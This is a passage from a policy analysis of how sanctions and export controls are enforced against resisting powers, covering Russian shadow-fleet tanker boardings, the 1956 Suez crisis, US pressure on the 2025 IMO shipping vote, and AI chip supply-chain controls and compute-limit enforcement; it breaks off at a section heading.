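In September 2017 the United States proposed a draft of Resolution 2375 that would have let navies use "all necessary measures" to inspect certain ships on the high seas. Russia and China would not accept this, and the final text again required the flag state's consent. A flag state that refuses consent must send the ship to a port. If it neither consents nor sends the ship to port, the Council's sanctions committee can consider putting the ship on its list. That December, Resolution 2397 required states to seize ships in their ports if they had good reason to think the ships had helped break the sanctions, and allowed them to seize such ships in their territorial waters.

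These rules leave the decision to whichever state controls the port or the water. UN experts later reported that North Korean ships were unloading coal near the Chinese port of Ningbo. Other navies could photograph the ships as they approached, but only China could seize them there.

### Tankers linked to Russia, Venezuela and Iran

Estonia was among the first European states to try stopping the shadow fleet that Russia uses to evade the price cap. On 11 April 2025 it boarded the *Kiwala*, which was heading for Russia without a valid flag, and released it two weeks later. On 13 May it tried to stop a second flagless tanker, the *Jaguar*. According to TimesLIVE's *Estonian navy 'tried to detain one of Russian shadow fleet'* (2025), the crew refused to cooperate, and an Estonian patrol followed the ship to Russian waters without boarding it. A Russian fighter jet appeared during the incident.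 The Estonian commander said only that force had been unnecessary, so it is not certain that the jet was why Estonia did not board.

Russia's navy then began to accompany some of these ships, and by the middle of 2025 this protection seemed to be working. The Maritime Executive's *Russian Warship Spotted Escorting Two Inbound Stateless Tankers* (2025) reports that a Russian corvette met two tankers at the English Channel that June and escorted them towards the Baltic. Denmark tracked another stateless tanker in and out of the Baltic the same month but did not try to stop it.

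In December 2025 the United States began to seize tankers that traded with Venezuela, several of which had also carried Iranian oil. The *Bella 1* refused a boarding in the third week of that month and fled into the Atlantic. On 24 December Russia gave the ship temporary permission to fly the Russian flag, and it was renamed the *Marinera*. CSIS's *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets* (2026) notes that Russia did this during the chase and without inspecting the ship. It says the change of flag probably broke Article 92 of the Law of the Sea convention, which forbids such changes during a voyage unless the ship's ownership or registration has really changed. Russia also asked Washington to end the pursuit and reportedly sent a submarine.

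American forces seized the *Marinera* anyway on 7 January 2026, about 200 kilometres south of Iceland (Barton, *US and UK highlight role of USCG Cutters, RFA Tideforce*, 2026). They had a warrant from an American court. Russia's transport ministry answered that no state may use force against a ship properly registered in another (News On AIR, 2026). Meduza's *O Bella, ciao! U.S. seizes sanctioned tanker after weeks-long Atlantic pursuit* (2026) mentions a brief standoff with the Russian escort, but the Russians did not fight for the ship. Two days later Donald Trump agreed to release two Russian crew members, while Moscow kept demanding the tanker.

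Russia had little reason to risk more. The ship was old and carried no oil, and it had been Russian for only two weeks. Moscow may also have wanted to stay on good terms with Trump while he was mediating over Ukraine.

European governments slowly became bolder during 2026. In January the French navy detained the *Grinch*, a tanker from Murmansk, and France's foreign minister said that its release in February had cost the owner several million euros. As late as May, a British minister said of sanctioned ships in British waters that "we haven't interdicted them" (London Loves Business, *Sanctions force Putin to divert warships to protect his illicit oil trade*). On 14 June, Royal Marines and police officers boarded the *Smyrtos* about 25 miles off the Isle of Wight (see also Singsit, 2026, *UK forces interdict Russian shadow fleet vessel in English Channel*). Cameroon had already struck the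 ship from its register, so no flag state could object.

A Russian frigate had been in the Channel since the end of April, evidently to escort tankers, as The Maritime Executive's *Russian Warships Linger in the English Channel* reported. The frigate did not prevent the boarding of the *Smyrtos*. Russia then kept a warship near Britain for most of the summer and autumn. The Royal Navy followed escorted cargo ships through the Channel in August and October, but its published accounts mention no boardings. In August, Russia said its forces were ready to "inspect and detain" ships of "hostile states", according to The Irish Times' *Putin signals Russian response if European states seize merchant vessels* (2026).

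Boardings kept increasing after that warning. IRINI, a European Union naval mission first sent to the Mediterranean to enforce the UN arms embargo on Libya, carried out six boardings between May and early November to check tankers' flags. On 13 November its personnel boarded the *Midag*, which was falsely claiming the flag of Zimbabwe. On 1 December Spanish commandos on another EU mission boarded the *Soufia 1* off Oman.

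| Ship | Boarding state | Legal ground | Russian protection | What happened to the ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Kiwala*, April 2025 | Estonia | No valid flag | None reported | Released after two weeks |
| *Jaguar*, May 2025 | None (Estonia tried) | No valid flag | A fighter aircraft | Reached Russia |
| *Marinera*, January 2026 | United States | American court warrant | New flag, submarine | Seized |
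| *Smyrtos*, June 2026 | Britain | Struck off the register | Frigate in the area | Detained |
| *Midag*, November 2026 | EU mission | False flag | None reported | Sailed on |
| *Soufia 1*, December 2026 | EU mission | No flag | None reported | Sailed on |

The *Midag* and the *Soufia 1* both continued their voyages, although boarding parties had confirmed that neither had a valid flag. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports maritime lawyers' reasons for this caution. European states have limited powers to confiscate a tanker, somebody has to pay for its upkeep, and nobody is sure what to do with the oil and the crew.

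So the risk to any one voyage remained small. Jauns.lv's *Putina naftas tankkuģu sargāšana novedusi Krievijas kara floti līdz bīstamai situācijai* cites a count of 13 tankers detained by NATO members by autumn 2026. The British government counted 184 sanctioned ships in its waters from March to May alone. Even if all 13 detained tankers had been among those 184 ships, the chance of detention would have been 7%, and the real figure was far lower.

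Interdiction on this scale cannot stop Russia's exports, but it makes them more expensive. The Royal Navy says tankers have changed their routes since the *Smyrtos*, and Jauns.lv reports some now sail west of Ireland to avoid the Channel. Unnamed NATO sources say escort duty has also kept Russian warships at sea when they should have been under repair. These claims come from governments that want to show their policy works, although anyone tracking ships' transponders could check the longer routes.

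### Suez: raising the cost of a war already under way

A major power can also put pressure on the enforcers rather than the target. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France wanted to restore international control of the canal and, if possible, bring down Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which then demanded that both sides withdraw from the canal, bombed Egyptian airfields and landed troops. Dwight Eisenhower, the American president, opposed the operation but did not threaten to fight his allies.

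He had no need to, because the pound had a fixed price of $2.80 and the Bank of England had to spend its dollars to keep it there. In November Britain lost about $279 million of its gold and dollar reserves, which fell below $2 billion, the level the Treasury regarded as the minimum for confidence. At that rate the rest would have lasted seven months. But once traders expect a devaluation, each wants to sell first, so the reserves could have run out much sooner.

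A loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would have calmed them, but Washington would not support one until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. It also held back a plan to supply Western Europe with oil, which was running short there because Egypt had blocked the canal with sunken ships and Syrian saboteurs had cut a major pipeline.

Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and announced on 3 December that its troops would leave. A week later the IMF approved about $1.3 billion in loans and credit. France had arranged its own IMF credit before the invasion and was more willing to continue, but could not easily do so without Britain.

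The ceasefire has several possible explanations. The Soviet Union had threatened Britain and France with force the day before. Egypt and Israel had also stopped fighting, so Britain and France had lost their excuse for intervening. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, reportedly told the cabinet that the loss of reserves was about three times its actual size. American pressure explains the withdrawal better than the ceasefire, because by December the Soviet threat was much less urgent and the pound was still in danger.

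In the earlier model's terms, Washington raised the cost to Britain, the sender, of carrying out its threat above anything it could gain at the canal. Washington could do this by waiting, because the pound would fall unless the Americans helped. Britain therefore had little reason to doubt the American threat, which grew worse with every week of delay. Britain could also count on American help once it complied, since Washington did not want to ruin an ally.

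### The shipping vote of 2025: raising the cost in advance

The United States used fewer resources to oppose a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. It threatened the governments that would have had to adopt the plan and enforce it on ships in their registers and ports. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft in April 2025 with 63 states in favour, and a vote on adoption was due that October.

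Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) traces the American threats. In April Washington left the talks and mentioned possible "reciprocal measures". Four government departments repeated the warning in August, and just before the October meeting the administration published a list of measures that included port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. According to ESG Today's *International Agreement to Decarbonize Shipping Delayed After Threats from U.S*, it also said it might bar ships registered in countries that supported the framework from American ports and impose sanctions on individual officials. On 17 October the members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year.

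For a small country that earns fees by registering foreign-owned ships, exclusion from American ports could be very expensive, because the owners would move to another flag. The benefits of the emissions plan would be spread across the world, and one small country's vote would probably not decide whether it passed. Even a slight chance of retaliation could therefore outweigh the reasons for voting in favour. Postponing the plan was also easier for opponents than defeating it. Postponement needed only a simple majority, whereas adoption needed two-thirds of the votes, and a worried government could support a delay without rejecting what it had backed in April.

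It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. Diplomats quoted in Ships & Ports' *How U.S. Pressure Derailed Adoption of IMO Net-Zero Framework* said several developing and smaller maritime countries withdrew their support because they feared retaliation. But Saudi Arabia and Russia also campaigned against the plan, and some governments had doubts about it anyway. The 63 countries that supported the plan in April would have defeated the delay if they had all opposed it, so the loss of support mattered, whatever caused it.

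The postponement has lasted longer than a year. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the talks produced a compromise text with weaker rules in December 2026. No version can now be adopted before October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*.

Britain was losing money every day when it gave way in 1956, but the governments at the IMO yielded to the threat of penalties that Washington never had to impose. The second threat was therefore much less of a burden on the United States. It might have been harder to carry out, though, because shutting out the ships of 63 countries would have disrupted America's own trade. The supporters could have voted together to test whether Washington would follow through, but each had reason to fear being singled out.

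### When the protector backs down

A naval escort poses a problem for the sender similar to that of the port ban. Suppose the sender values seizing a tanker at 10 and a naval clash at −200. It should then board only if the chance of a clash is below 5%. But a clash would be just as bad for the protector, which has little reason to open fire over one tanker once foreign marines have boarded it. The escort therefore protects the tanker mostly through the risk that an accident, such as a collision or a shot nobody ordered, will start a clash.

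This gives an advantage to whichever side gets into position first, as with Schelling's parked car. If a frigate is already beside the tanker, the sender has to make the dangerous move. The Americans had been following the *Marinera* for weeks before the escort approached, so Russia would have had to force them away. Keeping the tanker also mattered much less to Russia than avoiding a quarrel with Washington. Estonia was in a far weaker position with the *Jaguar*, because the ship was close to Russian waters and a clash would have been much more dangerous for Estonia than for the United States.

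The number of ships also limits how many Russia can escort. The 184 sanctioned ships that passed through British waters in three months amount to about two a day. *Royal Navy tracks Russian warships and 'shadow fleet' in English Channel* (Singsit, 2026) describes a British operation that followed two Russian warships and two cargo ships for three days. If one warship escorted two ships through every three days without a break, it would protect 20 of the 60 or so that pass each month. European navies can wait for ships without escorts, or board ships in areas where Russia has no escorts at all. 15min's *Pirmą kartą per 10 metų* reports that NATO officials told a British newspaper they had seen no Russian warships in the Mediterranean since June 2026.

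A protector therefore has a much better chance of getting a single valuable cargo through than of keeping a steady trade moving. Russia could probably have escorted one shipment of missiles past Europe, because the enforcer would have had only one chance to stop it and trying would have meant a clash. Russia cannot escort hundreds of tankers in the same way. A data centre would be even easier to protect, because it stays in one place and the protector can install air defences there before a crisis begins.

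Russia might make up for a shortage of escorts by retaliating elsewhere. It could detain European merchant ships, which far outnumber its warships and often sail without protection. As of early December 2026, its August warning had not stopped the boardings, but the EU missions had let the boarded tankers sail on, which gave Russia little reason to retaliate. If European governments began to keep the ships and sell the oil, Russia would have more reason to carry out its threat, and those governments might become less willing to stop tankers if it did.

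## Who controls the supply of AI chips

An advanced AI chip passes through only a few companies before it reaches a data centre, so a government with authority over one of them can withhold the chip without intercepting it at sea. Most of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls on these companies to limit China's access to compute, which is the closest any government has come so far to restricting compute against a major power's will. The controls' main purpose is to keep China from getting chips, so they can work even if China makes no concessions.

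### From design to data centre

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Making and using such a chip takes five steps:

1. Nvidia, in California, designs the chip with software from a few mostly American firms.
2. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. For the finest patterns it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw with light of a very short wavelength.
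3. Memory makers stack chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy.
4. TSMC packages the processor and the memory together.
5. Server makers build the result into computers, which cloud companies install and rent out.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only ASML makes EUV machines, three firms make HBM, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. TSMC also has no rival of similar scale in packaging.

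| Link | Main firms | Share | Rough time to replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | Nvidia: about 60% of the world's AI compute | 2–3 years for a new chip |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost all advanced chips | 4 years for TSMC to build elsewhere, longer for a rival |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Until about 2030 or later for China |
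| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 62%, 17% and 21% in mid-2025 | About 4 years behind the leaders |
| Cloud access | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (United States) | About 60% of the general cloud market | Months, if another provider has the chips |

The 2025 shares for Nvidia, memory and cloud services come from the research firms Epoch AI, Counterpoint and Synergy. The replacement times are guesses based on how long earlier projects took. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, although it already knew how to make the chips. ASML shipped its first EUV test machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with its machines only around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government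 wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### The Dutch and Japanese part

When the United States restricted sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, it could order American firms to stop at once. But other governments regulated the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron, which makes most of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from China since 2019, but ASML was still selling older deep ultraviolet machines there. A chipmaker can use these to make fairly advanced chips if it exposes each wafer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

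Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch controls that September, with some licences valid until the end of the year. Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 49% in the first quarter of 2024. Both governments had agreed to help, but their delay of about a year allowed this stockpiling. If they had refused outright, China could have kept buying.

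In October 2023 the United States widened its list of restricted chipmaking machines, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch lists, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Under its foreign direct product rules, American law can also cover an item made entirely abroad if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that rules of December 2024 extended this to foreign chipmaking machines containing any American integrated circuit, and told exporters to presume that all such machines contain one. But Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* mentions exceptions for companies based in allied countries, and Japan and the Netherlands were among the countries exempted.

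Washington could therefore respond to a Dutch refusal by ending the exemption. ASML would have reason to obey Washington, since it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. The Dutch government could order ASML not to comply, as European governments did with companies in the 1982 pipeline dispute, but it could not supply the light sources itself.

### How much compute China has

Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, or 5.5%. An earlier Epoch study of AI supercomputers counted by location and found about 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025, but its sample covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from November 2026, says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing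 power. If so, China's share of the world total cannot be above 6%. A count by owner leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and probably misses many smuggled ones.

Estimates of China's total compute vary even more. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and rented capacity, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It claimed to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. A companion ChinaTalk article reached the same figure from demand, by estimating that Chinese workloads need about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assuming that 20% of the country's chips are working at any time. The article considers 10–30% plausible, which gives a total anywhere from 1.9 million to 5.6 million, so the agreement between the two articles is weak evidence for either estimate.

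The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, later put China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, as the Russian trade site ServerNews reports. About 65% of the 2027 total would be chips of American design. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives two more parts of the forecast, which makes a rough breakdown possible:

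| Source of China's compute, end of 2027 (forecast before the November 2026 rule) | Share | Million H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 32% | 2.8 |
| Smuggled | 7% | 0.6 |
| Other chips of American design, mostly bought legally | 26% | 2.3 |
| Chips of other design, mostly Chinese | 35% | 3.1 |

(The last two rows assume that nearly all the rented and smuggled chips are American designs.)

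China's production is small compared with Nvidia's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its main AI chip in 2026. Epoch expects the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and names high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main obstacle to producing more. Huawei seems to be speeding up, though, because it has brought its next training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

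### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). The amount of smuggling is hard to establish.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates, partly from trade statistics, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in total. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Ordinary servers, which are legal, account for part of the gap, but shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000–450,000 a unit, a price that only AI servers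 reach. From public statistics alone, Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion worth of AI servers for 2026.

An H100 needs about a kilowatt of power, including cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.5 million of them. That is more than twice the 0.6 million smuggled chips that IFP forecast for a year later. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip shipments and has an interest in dramatic findings, though anyone can check the customs figures.

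Prosecutions have involved much smaller amounts than the trade that Nanos and colleagues estimate for 2026. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with exporting about 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, for which they had received $3.89 million from China (Combs 2025, *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip*). A case the next month involved at least $160 million of newer chips. Even that is under 2% of the estimated trade, so a smuggler might reasonably expect to avoid prosecution.

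The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026), Megaspeed sent about $12 billion worth of processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. The company has said there is no evidence of such exports. Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) says that Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, which is hard to reconcile with the $12 billion figure. American officials opened the inquiry in 2024, but by mid-November 2026 Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts what American firms may sell to the foreign companies on it.

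### Chips that Washington allowed

The United States has also let China buy some restricted chips. In October 2025 Donald Trump considered discussing sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with Xi Jinping. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers talked him out of it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*. That December Trump announced that China could buy the H200, an older chip with the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory.

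BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced in January that the bureau would judge each licence application for the H200 and similar chips individually, instead of presuming that it would refuse. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, testing by an independent American laboratory, and checks on who would use the chips remotely.

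By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all the approved chips, they would have made up about a fifth of the IFP's estimate of China's compute. But Nvidia calls its shipments limited and stopped them in November. Beijing had also reportedly blocked imports of some Nvidia chips the year before, probably to protect its own chipmakers.

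Allowing sales can weaken a restriction more than smuggling does, because legal buyers pay the normal price, get technical support, and can install the chips in large clusters without hiding them. Governments that the United States asks to give up their own sales to China will also notice if it allows such sales itself.

### Chips that China rents

A company barred from buying an advanced chip can often rent time on one. In October 2023 BIS required licences to export advanced chips to countries other than China if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that owned the chips and sold computing time to a Chinese customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

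Rented capacity made up about a fifth of China's compute by November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. But ChinaTalk estimates that rentals supplied the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s, or a third, of the compute that could train the most advanced models. The rented chips are in larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones and include Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can otherwise get only from smugglers.

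### The rule of 16 November 2026

On 16 November BIS issued a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each, 760 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

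BIS counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exporters must identify their customers' customers. If a data centre operator won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, though some buyers are exempt, including American-owned firms in the first five countries. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The rule can work without the support of the five Asian governments on this list, because data centres there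 depend on American chips much as foreign banks depend on dollars.

The rule also covers some installed chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it starts using chips it already has to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS cannot switch the chips off, but it can stop the operator from getting more.

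Some firms reacted before any enforcement. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. Nvidia will also require many foreign cloud companies to use software that reports where its chips are. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot's operations, who said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

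ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. BIS also now says that the 2023 wording always covered chips bought mainly to serve a Chinese renter, and advises companies that read it more narrowly to report themselves. This may weaken the assurance that complying with the new rule will keep firms safe, because a data centre that followed the 2023 rule as most lawyers understood it could now be punished.

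### The split in the American cabinet

BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, but the announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Commerce, which "has the pen", was delaying action on Megaspeed that his department and several others had sought for months. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* cites an Axios report that Trump had authorised a crackdown three times in 2026 and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly obstructed it. By then BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

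Trump played down the dispute, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. He said one of the two secretaries wanted good relations with Beijing and the other wanted "a blow-up". Huang had resigned on 12 November over an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, with Trump's backing.

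The department that has to enforce the rule therefore resisted it, and the president supports the executive who has argued hardest for selling to China. A foreign data centre deciding whether to drop its Chinese tenants will probably consider both. A government that makes such a threat can lose credibility this way even if every other government supports it.

### Beijing's countermeasures

China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. China can also restrict materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of natural graphite and 36% of mined antimony, according to American government estimates for 2025 in The Straits Times. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December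 2024 in response to American chip controls, and suspended the ban after a trade truce in late 2025. Its export controls also helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

China has so far held back from enforcing its ban on mineral exports to the United States. Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November, and five days later the ministry extended the ban's suspension. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the extension as an attempt to preserve the truce. But it lasts only until 27 January 2027. Licensing requirements for the minerals and a ban on sales to American military users remain in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

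The timing favours Beijing because the trade truce ends on 10 January and the mineral suspension on 27 January, both before data centres need their licences on 17 February. China can therefore retaliate, or threaten to, while BIS is still deciding how strictly to judge the applications. Its minerals don't help it make AI chips, but China can use them to make withholding the chips more damaging to the United States.

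### What each refusal would remove

| State that refuses | Levers lost | Levers left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Nvidia's and AMD's designs, design software, the largest clouds, Micron's memory, authority over foreign firms that use American technology | Fabrication, EUV machines and Korean memory, if those governments would act against Washington |
| China | Control of Chinese factories, data centres and buyers | Every foreign link |
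| Taiwan | Most advanced fabrication and packaging | Designs, machines, memory, clouds |
| Netherlands | EUV machines and the best older ones | Chips, memory, clouds |
| South Korea | Most HBM | Designs, fabrication, machines, clouds |
| Japan | Coating machines and other chipmaking supplies | Chips, memory, clouds, EUV machines |

Without the United States, a limit on compute would lose most of its means of enforcement. Taiwan or the Netherlands could physically stop the supply of new advanced chips, but Taiwan relies on American arms, and neither seems likely to cut off Nvidia against Washington's wishes. The United States also already has most of the world's AI compute, so stopping new supplies would leave it with more than anyone else.

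A refusal by one of the smaller suppliers does less damage, and the others can partly make up for it. If Taiwan declined to join, TSMC still could not sell Nvidia's designs without Nvidia. But it could make chips for Chinese designers, which it has already done by mistake. In 2024 investigators discovered that TSMC had made processor dies for Huawei, probably more than two million, that were ordered by a company that appeared to be an ordinary customer. The November rule closes a route by which chip factories could clear such orders themselves. Chinese firms also stockpiled Korean high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024, and it became Huawei's main bottleneck only once those stocks ran down.

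China's refusal leaves its own factories, its existing chips and any chips it can smuggle in outside the limit. In the IFP forecast, chips of non-American design would give it about 3.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over a hundred days takes about 29,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of that total. Foreign controls therefore cannot stop China from training a model of that size. They can still hinder much larger runs and limit how many runs China does at once. American officials mostly defend the controls as a way of keeping a lead.

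### New chips and installed chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: bringing new chips under control, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and making sure that nobody uses monitored chips to break the rules. New chips are easier to control because they all come from a few factories. Inspectors can follow each one from fabrication to installation, and if tracking fails, governments can halt production.

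Stopping supplies does not remove chips that are already installed, and these can run for years. If a tenth of a country's remaining chips failed each year and it got no new ones, it would still have 59% of them after five years. To reduce the number faster, enforcers have to find the chips and then persuade or force someone to switch them off.

AI chips are hard to locate. Of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them but had found the buildings housing only 15%, though they had looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search.

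Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or hospital, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. An owner might be able to hide even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though this would be difficult.

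### The enforcement breaking point

These limits matter more as training becomes more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. When developers can build a dangerous system with less compute, the threshold has to come down to cover it, so more actors can break the limit and each needs a smaller site.

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third every year, about the pace Epoch has estimated for language models. Suppose also that a violator has a hundred days to train it and uses H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, drawing a kilowatt and costing $30,000.

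| Years from now | FLOP needed | Chips | Cost of the chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 28,900 | $870 million | 29 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | $290 million | 10 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | $96 million | 3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | $32 million | 1 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | $11 million | 0.4 MW |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | $3.6 million | 0.1 MW |

Satellite detection stops working after about a year, when the site falls below 10 megawatts. After a little more than three years, the run fits under the 760-chip limit in the American rule on data centres. By the fifth year, the 400 old A100s in the smuggling case of November 2025 would be enough for the run. At the start only a large company or a state could afford the chips, but by the fourth year a university or a criminal group might be able to.

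The result depends on the assumptions. Each stage comes about two years later if the system needs 10²⁷ FLOP, or a year sooner if the violator can wait three hundred days. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and intelligence agencies may find smaller sites than researchers can with public images.

Controlling the supply of new chips remains possible after data centres become too small to detect, because the factories that make advanced chips are still large. But supply controls can only stop hidden stockpiles from growing, and the theft of a few hundred chips matters more when a data centre needs only that many.

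Koopmanschap and Barten leave out politics, which would probably make the breaking point come sooner in a country that refuses to cooperate. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but they can find only large sites. To find smaller ones, enforcers would need flights over the country, electricity records, building permits and people willing to talk. The government can block the flights, withhold the documents and punish the people who talk. Satellites might still detect 30,000 chips in one place, but a power that needs only 3,000 could keep them hidden by refusing to cooperate.

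## Proposed limits on AI training and how they would be enforced against a refusing power

No international limit on AI training exists yet, so no power has refused to enforce one. But the United States and China have both said enough in public for other governments to guess how much help to expect from them in enforcing a limit.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

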